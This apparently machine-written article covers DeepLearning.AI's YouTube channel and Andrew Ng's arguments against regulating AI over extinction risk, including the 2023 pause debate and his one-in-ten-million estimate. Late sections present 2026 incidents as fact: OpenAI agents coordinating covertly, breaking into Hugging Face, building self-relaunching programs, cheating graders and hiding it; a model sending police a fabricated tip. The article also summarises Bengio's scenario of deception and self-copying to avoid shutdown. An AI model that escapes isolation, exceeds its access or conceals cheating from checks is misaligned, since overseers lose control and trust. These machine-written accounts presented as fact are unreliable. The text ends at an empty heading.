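# DeepLearning.AI's YouTube Channel and Andrew Ng's Case Against Regulating AI for Extinction Risk

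## The channel, its courses and interviews, and the 2023 broadcast against a pause

DeepLearning.AI is an education company that the computer scientist Andrew Ng founded in 2017 to teach people how to build systems with artificial intelligence (AI). It sells courses, publishes a weekly newsletter called The Batch, and runs a YouTube channel of lessons, interviews and recorded events. Ng has also used the channel and the newsletter to argue that fears of AI killing all humans are overblown. He argues that laws based on those fears would do harm, above all to open-source AI, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Ng gave an early and fairly full statement of this case in April 2023, when he and a colleague went live on the channel to oppose a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

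### Ng and his company

Ng was a well-known researcher and teacher long before he began arguing about AI regulation. According to Stanford HAI's faculty profile, *Andrew Ng*, he founded and led Google Brain, Google's project in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), served as chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and is an adjunct professor at Stanford University. In 2011 he taught an online machine learning course at Stanford that enrolled over 100,000 students. A year later he and Daphne Koller founded Coursera, which offers university courses online. According to *Courses*, a page on his website, he started DeepLearning.AI to make AI education more accessible. The World Economic Forum's *Andrew Ng* also lists him as managing general partner of AI Fund and executive chairman of LandingAI. He therefore has a financial interest in many people building AI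 products, and he also believes in that goal, but neither fact shows whether he is right.

The channel began by promoting a single product, the Deep Learning Specialization, a five-course sequence on Coursera. An early channel description, preserved on the YouTube data site Stats.Video, offered videos from the specialization and promised the last two courses soon. Lessons from later Coursera programmes followed. Tech.co's *Top 8 Best YouTube Channels for Free AI Tutorials* found 41 videos from the Machine Learning Specialization and 40 on machine learning engineering, as well as regular livestreams. The company also makes short courses with AI firms, and it uses the channel to announce them and send viewers to its own site. One, made with Anthropic, teaches the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a language model to outside tools and data.

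The company mostly sells structure and practice around such lessons. In 2025 it introduced *DeepLearning.AI Pro*, a subscription that bundles courses, certificates and projects. *Become a DeepLearning.AI Member*, a draft of its price page, lists Pro at $30 a month and the short courses as free. In *DeepLearning.AI Membership*, the company advertises more than 150 courses, some with teachers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It also dismisses YouTube tutorials there as "instruction without depth", though it runs a YouTube channel itself.

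Figures for the channel's reach are poor. PW Skills, an Indian education company, listed it with 273,000 subscribers and 399 videos in a guide to AI channels for 2026, but did not say when it took the count. The company behind the channel often quotes a much larger figure, seven million learners, for its courses. That figure is undated, and the company does not explain whether a learner is someone who enrolled or someone who finished, or whether one person is counted once per course. Elsewhere on the same membership page, the company says ten million learners trust its instructors. *Thank You for Learning With Us This Year* (2025), the company's end-of-year message, gives a firmer figure of more than 1.2 million people enrolled during 2025, including over 300,000 in a course on writing prompts for ChatGPT.

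The overlap between viewers and learners is unknown, since people can watch videos without enrolling or enrol without visiting YouTube. Neither total measures influence on policy. Someone who signed up to learn Python may never have heard Ng discuss regulation, let alone agreed with him, and a legislator who did hear him counts the same as anyone else.

The Batch is probably the better guide to Ng's opinions, because an issue usually opens with a letter he signs. In *The Batch Newsletter*, the company describes the newsletter's readers as engineers, executives and enthusiasts. *Sign up for Data Points*, a notice for a sister publication, claims that The Batch has more subscribers than any other AI newsletter in the world, but gives no number.

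### Heroes of Deep Learning

The channel's early material includes *Heroes of Deep Learning*, a series of interviews that Ng recorded for the Deep Learning Specialization. He wanted students to meet the people behind the ideas and get career advice from them. The company's index of the series, *AI Heroes*, lists nine guests: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Ian Goodfellow, Andrej Karpathy, Pieter Abbeel, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Yuanqing Lin and Dawn Song. A review of the series by Analytics Vidhya (2018) includes all of them except Song, so those eight interviews date from between the company's founding in 2017 and September 2018.

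Ng asked Hinton and Bengio much the same questions: how they got into the field, which of their inventions they were proudest of, what deep learning has to do with the brain, and what a beginner should do. Their answers were often technical. In the *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, Ng asked what had turned out to be wrong over thirty years, and Bengio described a mistake of his own. Networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that uses derivatives to work out how much each connection contributed to an error. Like everyone else in the 1990s, Bengio had therefore assumed that the function inside each artificial neuron had to be smooth. The rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, x), is flat for every negative input, so its derivative there is zero, and he expected the learning signal to vanish. When his group tried it in deep networks around 2010, it worked better than the smooth functions.

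In the *Geoffrey Hinton Interview*, Hinton said that a thought is a large vector of neural activity, a long list of numbers that causes other such lists. He called it a huge mistake to suppose, as older AI researchers had, that thoughts must be something like sentences because words go into a mind and words come out. He also told Ng that people's relationship to computers had changed: "Instead of programming them, we now show them." He advised contrarians to trust their intuitions, since nothing else would help if those intuitions were bad.

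Neither conversation touched on danger. Bengio complained that the systems of the day were too weak and that their errors suggested "a very superficial understanding of the world". By the middle of 2023 he and Hinton had both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goodfellow and Song also signed, so the signatories include at least four of Ng's nine heroes. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies make courses with DeepLearning.AI, signed too. Ng's disagreement over extinction risk is thus largely with people he has taught alongside, though LeCun stayed on his side. Ng took the matter up with Hinton directly later that year.

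### The pause letter

The broadcast responded to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

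Over 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March. Two days later the organisers counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total eventually passed 31,000. Some early names were false because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added people who had never seen it. The FAQs also state that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others.

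Extinction was only part of the signatories' case. They described laboratories racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines flood public debate with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, or "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and they argued that unelected technology executives should not make those decisions. They also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to have independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power used to build them, and said that point had come.

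### The broadcast of 7 April 2023

DeepLearning.AI announced the event under the title *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). Ng appeared with LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a professor at New York University and a Turing Award winner. VentureBeat reported an audience of thousands, and no more precise figure seems to exist. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform later offered the recording as learning material in *Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng*, calling it a "captivating debate". It was hardly a debate, since no signatory of the pause letter took part, the title gave the conclusion in advance, and the only challenges came from audience questions.

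Ng first objected that a pause would hurt the people AI applications serve. He granted that AI brought real harms, naming bias, unfairness and concentration of power, but thought it was also creating enormous value in education, health care and coaching, and that a model better than GPT-4 would improve all of those applications. (VentureBeat misattributed this passage to LeCun.) LeCun went further and saw the proposal as "a new wave of obscurantism". He compared it to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, after which, he said, a region once dominant in mathematics and science became an intellectual backwater.

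The loss from a pause is real but easy to overstate. The signatories left GPT-4 and everything built on it in use, so users stood to lose the next generation's improvements for six months. LeCun's analogy to printing also has a weakness. He acknowledged that printing had helped to bring on a couple of centuries of religious war in Europe, but judged it good overall. That reasoning works for harms from which a society recovers, which excludes the signatories' worst case.

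Ng then argued that nobody could carry out a pause, because laboratories and countries were competing and it was not practical to ask them to slow down. He said the only thing worse would be for governments to legislate one, which he called terrible innovation policy because officials would be slowing a technology they did not fully understand. He preferred more safety research, transparency, auditing and public money for basic research.

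Much of that list is also in the letter, where the signatories asked for auditing and for public funding of safety research. The organisers had considered competition too, and it was their reason for wanting a collective pause. They suspected that the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt unable to stop alone, and thought that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. For enforcement, they proposed measuring the total computation used to train a model, and said that very few organisations could train anything above GPT-4's level. They added that six months was too short for anybody else to catch up. The remaining dispute was whether governments should compel a pause if the laboratories would not agree to one. The laboratories did not agree, so Ng was right about a voluntary pause, and no government tried to compel one.

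Both men thought human-level AI was a long way off. Ng argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across intellectual tasks, was thirty to fifty years away, a six-month pause in 2023 could make little difference to how it turned out. LeCun pointed to what the models of early 2023 lacked. They were fluent, and people mistake fluency for intelligence, but they had learned almost entirely from text, about a trillion words that would take a person some 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, yet the industry still had no fully self-driving car and no robot to clear the dinner table. LeCun did expect machines to equal or surpass humans in every domain within a few decades, but he said that working out how to make such a machine safe before anyone had a blueprint for it was like designing seat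 belts before the car.

Ng's version of the argument depends wholly on the AGI forecast, since six months is one per cent of fifty years but ten per cent of five. The organisers said they were assuming that AGI was possible and nearer than many had expected. They allowed that they might be wrong, but wrote that if they were right, the implications were profound. Their argument rests on the consequences of error, so a long timeline answers it only for someone who is confident of that timeline. In his version, LeCun called the models' grasp of reality "extremely superficial". Bengio had made almost exactly the same complaint to Ng some five years earlier, but had since helped to draft the letter.

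Ng said that for humans to lose control, an AI would have to reach AGI and then outwit billions of people who did not want it to harm them, which he found implausible for decades, perhaps centuries. LeCun gave two more reasons not to worry. He said that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to give it good objectives, and that the urge to dominate belongs to social species such as humans, so a machine would have it only if its designers put it there. The second argument does not address the signatories' main worry. Russell had argued in *Human Compatible* (2019), which the letter cites, that a machine could be dangerous without wanting power if it competently pursued a badly chosen objective.

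LeCun was the main advocate of another point, that governments should regulate products and leave research alone, as they already do with drugs, cars and aircraft. Early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and society made them safer as the harms appeared. In his view, makers of AI products should likewise release them on a small scale first and withdraw any that do real harm. Ng agreed almost entirely, and spoke of releasing systems in a contained way and gradually widening access.

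The distinction between research and products fits the proposed pause less well than it seems to. LeCun himself insisted that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research. If so, a pause on training its successors would mainly affect products. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Russell similarly complained that people were misreading the letter as a ban on AI research. The real disagreement was over timing. LeCun would act after a small trial had shown harm, whereas the signatories wanted developers to show beforehand that a system was safe beyond reasonable doubt. LeCun's method is ordinary in engineering, and it relies on the first serious failure being small.

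Ng made one exception to the rule about research. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to set rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some of them had already halted such work voluntarily. The organisers of the pause cited the conference as a precedent. Ng thought the biologists had been right, because they were working with things like monkey viruses, a new disease could have escaped from a laboratory, and no government can switch off a pathogen once it is loose. He saw no comparable route by which an AI could escape. So Ng accepts limits on research where he sees a plausible path to catastrophe, but he disagrees with the signatories about whether AI has one. His criticism also answers a slightly different claim from the one the organisers made. When asked whether anyone had done something like this before, they cited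 Asilomar as proof that scientists can stop, write rules and resume, with what they said was huge progress afterwards. Asilomar can be a precedent for that even if the hazards are very different.

The contrast with pathogens led Ng to his last defence, that if an AI system did cause harm, governments could fairly quickly pass laws to make companies shut down their servers. This is somewhat persuasive for a model that runs only on its owner's machines, provided that somebody notices the harm in time. It is much less persuasive for open-source AI. A few minutes later, when a listener asked whether a handful of companies would own the most advanced models, Ng called Meta's release of its LLaMA model "a great thing". Meta had given LLaMA's weights to researchers that February. Within weeks copies were circulating on the open internet, and no order to Meta could have recalled them. Ng did not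 address this problem, although open-source AI is the kind he most wants to protect.

A listener asked what to make of such sharp disagreement among experts, given that Bengio had signed the open letter. LeCun, a friend of Bengio's since the 1980s, attributed the disagreement partly to politics, saying that Bengio distrusted companies that controlled a technology for profit. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement by Bengio's institute, Mila, quoted the letter's warning of an out-of-control race to build ever more powerful digital minds.

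Ng repeated the case more combatively in The Batch the following week. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), he called people who feared runaway AI "AI doomsayers" and described the attention they had won as a wake-up call for optimists. He also argued that talk of speculative risks draws effort away from present ones such as bias and job losses, a point he had only touched on during the broadcast. The organisers had already denied that the two compete. In a postscript, Ng thanked the linguist Emily Bender for a line-by-line analysis of how the proposal fed hype about AI. The letter's first reference is a paper by Bender and three colleagues on the dangers of large language models.

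## Why Ng thinks human extinction from AI is implausible

Ng's best-known argument against worrying about extinction dates from 2015, when he thought AI might turn dangerous hundreds or thousands of years in the future, if ever. By the 2023 broadcast he had shortened his forecast a great deal, saying human-level AI might be thirty to fifty years away. He also added two arguments after 2015. He complained that people who feared extinction could not tell him concretely how it would happen, and he gave the US Senate a rough calculation that put the chance at about one in ten million per century.

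### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Ng, then at Baidu, compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison seems to go back to an interview with the news site Fusion, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots* and which Robohub (2015) reposted on 27 February 2015. Ng said that once people had colonised Mars, overcrowding and pollution might well kill some of them, but that nobody could usefully work on the problem now, and he felt the same about evil AI. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he used the comparison again at a conference in March 2016, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted it a year later. Each time he thought job losses were a more serious concern.

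Ng claimed that dangerous AI is very far off and that early work on it would be wasted. His evidence for the first claim was how poorly machines learned. Translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He told Fortune (2015) that fears of superintelligence were overblown partly because the method then in use, supervised learning, was "such a narrow form of learning". In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples to map inputs to outputs. Humans learn in many other ways, and he thought nobody had yet found the right ideas for getting machines to do the same.

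In 2019, Stuart Russell answered Ng's Mars comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on how far off the problem is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. He also thought the comparison was wrong because no one is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas researchers were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison for their work was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe on arrival.

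The asteroid example is slightly too favourable to Russell, since astronomers can compute an orbit and nobody can compute when superintelligence will arrive. His argument for preparing early still holds, because it requires only a fair chance that the warning will be too short. Ng's second claim, that early work would be wasted, is a better defence, but later evidence counts against it. By October 2023, The Batch (2023) was crediting safer models to methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Researchers were already developing that method in 2017, the year Ng repeated his comparison at Stanford. Their early work proved useful, although nobody knows whether such methods would control a superintelligent machine.

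### Conversations with Hinton and others

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement led Ng to ask its supporters what they had in mind. In his letter *Existential Risk?* (June 2023), he admitted that he did not understand how AI could cause extinction. But he greatly respected Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed, and felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He promised to talk to people with a thoughtful case for the risk and to report back.

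Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak about the dangers, was one of them. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, he and Ng agreed that AI researchers needed something like the consensus climate scientists had reached about warming. Otherwise, Hinton said, people could pick whichever expert suited their agenda. The two also agreed that large language models understand the world to some extent, but they did not settle what the main threats were or how urgent they might be.

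Ng explained that last view in *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023). Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a language model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or even that there was a board. The model's internal activations still came to represent the positions of the pieces and the legal moves. Ng concluded that it had built a model of the game, and he had little doubt that systems trained on human text also build models of the world. This concession weakens the technical half of the Mars argument. Eight years earlier he had argued that dangerous AI was far off because machine learning was so narrow, but he now believed that predicting text had taught machines something fairly general. However, a machine that understands more is not necessarily dangerous, and Ng did not treat this understanding as evidence of extinction risk.

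In that year's Halloween issue of The Batch, Ng reported that the people he had consulted worried that somebody might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found these accounts "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth will not bring hostile aliens.

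Ng is right that a claim does not gain weight by being hard to refute. But people can describe a mechanism without knowing the eventual outcome, and Bengio (2023) described one in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for the Senate forum that he and Ng attended in December. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they cannot verify what goal it acquires. A sufficiently capable system might adopt the reward as a goal in itself and take control from its operators to secure it. To avoid a shutdown, it might deceive people, copy itself to other computers or form coalitions with other AIs.

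Bengio did not specify the final blow. One can defend this by pointing out that a person can be confident of losing to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, without being able to predict its moves. Russell used the same program to explain why a superintelligent machine would be hard to switch off. But this defence excuses pessimists from ever giving details, and it persuades only someone who already accepts that the machine will be far more capable than people and that its aims will conflict with human aims.

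To see how AI might cause extinction, Ng tried to get ChatGPT to kill everyone. Thubron describes the test in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*. Ng first set up a function that would supposedly start a worldwide nuclear war. Next, he told the chatbot that people were the main source of carbon emissions and asked it to cut those emissions. However he worded the request, it proposed nothing worse than measures such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that the models of the day obeyed the law and avoided harming people by default.

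The test shows that GPT-4's training withstood a simple version of a familiar scenario, but not that failures are rare. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a rate below 0.1%, Ng would have needed about 3,000 clean attempts under realistic conditions. Attackers would also try harder than he did. Bengio mentioned that researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer without its usual limits when typed before a request. A chatbot's answers in conversation are also weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task.

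### One in ten million

Ng made his most precise case in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, prepared for the forum on 6 December 2023. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on people's habit of overestimating the likelihood of vivid, improbable disasters. He thought even AI scientists did this, so averaging their opinions would not help. He proposed using a Fermi estimate instead, which means splitting a catastrophe into steps, guessing the chance of each and multiplying those chances. His example was an AI takeover that kills everyone within the next hundred years.

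First, one of the world's top AI systems would have to pick a goal that involves wiping out humanity, whether deliberately or by accident. Ng put this below 0.1%, because today's advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. Then the other leading systems would have to fail to identify the rogue one and stop it. He put that below 1%, given the growing ability of companies, academics and others to spot AI risks. Finally, the rogue system would need the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons or by manipulating the people who control them. Killing every human probably requires making Earth uninhabitable, and governments guard the tools that could do it, so he put this below 1% as well. The product is

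0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million per century, which Ng restated as one extinction in about a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical, meant to illustrate the method, and said that some of his assumptions were debatable. He also wrote that he believed the risk of this scenario to be "vanishingly small" regardless, so his caveat applies to the number more than to the conclusion.

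An estimate of this kind makes it easy to see how much depends on each guess.

| Assumption | AI adopts a lethal goal | Other systems fail to stop it | It gains the means | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Each figure ten times higher | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ng's first figure, with later steps likelier once it happens | 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
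| High figures throughout | 10% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 40 |

To reach a 10% chance of extinction by this route alone, a pessimist would have to give each step a probability of about 46% on average.

Multiplying the figures is correct only if the second is the chance that other systems fail given that one has already gone rogue, and the third assumes both earlier failures. Ng's reasons don't account for this. If a leading system has gone rogue, its safety training has failed, and competing systems trained in similar ways may share the fault. Some might join it, as in Bengio's coalitions. A system that has got past all the others has also shown skills that would help it obtain weapons. The third row of the table keeps Ng's first figure but allows for this dependence, which raises the risk a thousandfold.

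The first figure is also a stronger claim than it seems, because it covers every top system for a century. If developers build ten such systems a year, or a thousand in total, the figure requires each to have only about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue. A few conversations with GPT-4 are far too little evidence for a chance that low.

Ng's estimate also covers only one route to extinction, in which a single rogue system seizes the means to kill everyone. The total risk has to include other routes. Bengio described a gradual loss of control in which organisations hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, so there may never be a moment when anyone would raise the alarm. Ng discussed bioweapons separately in his statement and argued that the laboratory work would stay hard even with AI's advice, but he gave no probability. One in ten million is therefore his figure for one scenario,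 although *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports it as his odds of extinction from AI in general.

Other people's estimates are far higher than Ng's but rest on even less arithmetic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, at least a million times Ng's, and Amodei's as 10% to 25%, for a "catastrophic outcome", which could fall short of extinction. Hinton called all such numbers wild guesses based on gut feeling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave an argument instead of a number. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that humans had caused a mass extinction of other species without hostility, by pursuing goals that conflicted with theirs. He thought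 human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before anyone could align it with human interests.

That claim is conditional, so turning it into a probability requires estimating the chance that such AI arrives and that alignment is still unsolved. It explains much of the gap with Ng. His last step gives AI a chance of under 1% of gaining the means to kill everyone. That is reasonable for a system like those of 2023 but hard to defend for one much cleverer than any human. Much therefore depends on how soon AI of that kind appears.

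### Ng's record as a forecaster

Some of Ng's forecasts about AI have been wrong. strategy+business' *An Advocate of Deep Learning* reports that he described Baidu's plan to have commercial self-driving cars on the road by 2018, if regulators moved quickly. Baidu missed the date, and Ng has since admitted that he was too optimistic about self-driving. In 2016 he also suggested that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. This rule of thumb worked quite well for recognising faces or transcribing speech. It worked less well for driving, which consists largely of quick judgements but also requires sensible behaviour in very rare situations.

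The rule is now obsolete as a guide to what AI cannot do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) notes that two mathematicians had spent most of a year on the problem using AI tools, and that one of them questions whether OpenAI's model learned from his drafts. Whether or not it did, solving the problem is far harder than the tasks that take a person a second. In the 2015 interview, Ng said that machines would be creative some day, but that it might take hundreds of years.

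Ng expected too much of cars and too little of abstract reasoning, and the second error matters more for extinction risk. In 2017 he was still saying at Stanford that human-level AI was hundreds or thousands of years away. In 2023 he put it at thirty to fifty years, or between 2053 and 2073, so it is too early to judge that forecast. AI already does research that very few people could do, but it also makes strange mistakes. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its smaller models, while doing sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages, had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder they had not solved. Thirty years looks too long, though much depends on what one counts as human-level.

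Even by Ng's own forecast, human-level AI would exist for at least half of the century his Senate estimate covers. But he justified his lowest figure, 0.1%, by referring to the AI systems of 2023.

### The break-ins of 2026

Events in 2026 tested that reason. During trials at several companies, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers. The largest case, according to The Batch, came in July, when OpenAI gave agents a set of hacking exercises. Agents that were stuck found they could leave one another messages in the names of folders on an internal server. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate posted more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned one another work. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they gained administrator access and built programs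 that relaunched themselves when deleted. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They kept going to learn how the grader worked and to hide the cheating from a check that the grader did not perform.

None of these agents adopted a goal that involved killing anyone, so they do not refute Ng's 0.1% figure. But they weaken his reason for it, that AI systems know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that the intrusion was out of bounds and unethical, and went ahead anyway. OpenAI blamed training that had reinforced cheating, tasks that the agents could not finish, and the spread of goals from one agent to another. The first explanation is close to the mechanism in Bengio's statement, in which a system learns to pursue reward instead of what its developers wanted. Google's Gemini models behaved less badly in another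 set of tests, where they got into three companies' systems but, according to Google, stopped each time before finishing.

The evidence is mixed for Ng's second step, that other AI systems would catch a rogue one. The July agents helped one another, in some cases at the risk of failing their own tasks. But they all belonged to OpenAI, and a competitor's system might have raised the alarm. Automated detection also seems to work. OpenAI said that monitors that follow a model's reasoning would have flagged the breach more than a day in advance, but it had not used them on these tests. Ng's 1% therefore has to include the chance that no one uses the monitors.

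Ng's case is strongest on the last step, gaining the means to kill everyone. The agents exploited flaws that a skilled human could have found, and they succeeded because they made so many attempts. Administrator access to a company's servers is very far from the power to make Earth uninhabitable. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, likewise found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. This is reassuring about 2026 but is much weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

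The Batch concluded in its Halloween issue, which Ng introduced, that the agents had worked together toward one narrow goal, passing a test, and that the remedy was better software engineering and safety practices "rather than a pause in AI development". Isolated test environments, short-lived credentials and working monitors would probably have prevented most of the July damage. But the newsletter also recommended that developers train agents to stop when they cannot finish a task within the rules. That is harder than configuring a server, since OpenAI's training had taught its agents something closer to the opposite.

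Ng had been blunter on 17 September, when he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". He was responding to a new wave of them. An Anthropic researcher had resigned on 8 September and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers put the odds of AI destroying humanity in double digits. Ng also suspected a publicity campaign, as he had in 2023, and Constantin remarked that his wording had barely changed in three years. Six weeks later, his own newsletter reported on AI systems that conspire, knowingly break rules and resist deletion. "Science fiction" no longer describes those behaviours, though it is still a fair description of an AI that sets out to kill everyone, which nobody has observed.

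## Regulating uses instead of models, and the charge that large companies exploit fear

Ng bases his views on regulation on a comparison between AI and electricity that he was making well before the 2023 broadcast. By January 2017, when he gave a talk at Stanford's business school titled "Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity", he was telling audiences that AI would transform nearly every industry, as electricity had a century earlier. He concludes that governments should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. He says so many proposals target the models because large companies spread fear of extinction to burden their open-source competitors.

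### From electricity to a rule for law

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the economy. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Ng put AI in the same class because people already used it for tutoring, loan decisions, detecting disease and much else. He also argued that a specialist doctor or a good tutor is expensive because it takes years to feed, educate and train a person, whereas AI could become cheap enough for anyone to hire. If he is right, slowing AI down would hold back every industry.

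Ng's rule for regulation depends on a distinction between technologies and applications. Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor was a technology, and a blender or electric car that contains one is an application. A motor has so many uses that nobody can say in general what would make it safe, but a regulator can easily list what might go wrong with a blender. Ng regards an AI model as equivalent to the motor, "essentially a piece of math" until engineers build it into something with a purpose, such as medical diagnosis. A regulator can then ask whether a diagnostic device is safe, or whether lending software discriminates.

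Ng attacks some AI regulation but supports other kinds. Besides supporting rules for each use, he told the senators that duties should grow with an application's reach, much as US workplace safety rules require more of large employers. A chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100, and its owner can better afford to comply. He would also make large platforms give information to government agencies, academics and journalists, because the public had learned about the harms of social media largely through whistleblowers and luck. He wanted Congress to extend the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act from social media to any company that delivers content to a large audience. He also wanted agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy to get more money and a mandate to estimate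 the chances of realistic AI disasters.

Governments don't regulate electricity quite as Ng's rule suggests. They license nuclear power stations before the stations start operating, regardless of how customers will use the electricity. The US Department of Energy also regulates electric motors by horsepower, though it does this to save energy, not because powerful motors are dangerous. Such rules address harms that don't depend on the buyer's purpose.

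AI can cause harms of that kind too. Under Ng's definition, a system that its maker is still testing in a data centre, with no outside users, is a technology and not yet an application. OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Rules for medical devices or lending would not have applied to them, and neither would a rule based on reach, since they had no customers. Laws against computer intrusion still apply, but only after a break-in has happened. This is the largest gap in Ng's scheme. He could fill it with a narrow rule on how companies test dangerous capabilities, but he would then have to accept one rule that regulates the technology itself.

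### The 2023 executive order

Ng's main American example of bad policy was President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protections against theft of the model's weights, and its safety test results. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so probably no language model then in use exceeded it. The order did not require permission to train or release a model.

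Ng objected that large models are not inherently more dangerous than small ones, and he compared them to motors. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either could go into a dangerous medical device, run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or help steer a nuclear weapon. Similarly, he argued, both small and large models can give bad medical advice or generate disinformation.

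Regulators have to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do. Developers can calculate the amount of computation before training starts and count it afterwards. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and very few companies can afford 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore works as a filter, and its supporters can defend it without equating size with danger. The test results that a developer then has to report are better evidence of danger. Ng's examples don't really weaken this defence, because most of them are harms that a model of any size can do. The order was aimed at abilities that appear first in the largest models, such as finding security flaws that experts have missed.

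The filter does become less accurate over time. Better training methods let a small model match a large one from a few years earlier, and a model can gain ability by doing more computation when it answers. A fixed threshold will soon miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones, so the order allowed the Commerce Department to revise it.

Ng's own measure, reach, has similar faults. It works for disinformation, where harm grows with the audience, but it is almost no use to a regulator assessing bioweapons risk, where one competent user may be enough to cause harm. If reach is good enough to decide who must be more transparent with the public, it is hard to see why computation is not good enough to decide who must report to the government.

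No one knows whether the reporting duty would have hurt open-source AI. The order required the Commerce Department to study models with public weights, and in 2024 the department advised against restricting them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

The EU AI Act regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter in The Batch, Ng praised the draft for assessing the risks of particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications, but objected to its "onerous reporting requirements" for developers of the underlying models. France and Germany had just raised the same objection, and he hoped they would prevail. The final law still included duties for those developers. Constantin points out that one paragraph of it lists both cyberattacks and loss of control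 among the risks of powerful models, so European legislators did not accept that loss of control is fiction.

### Who gains from fear

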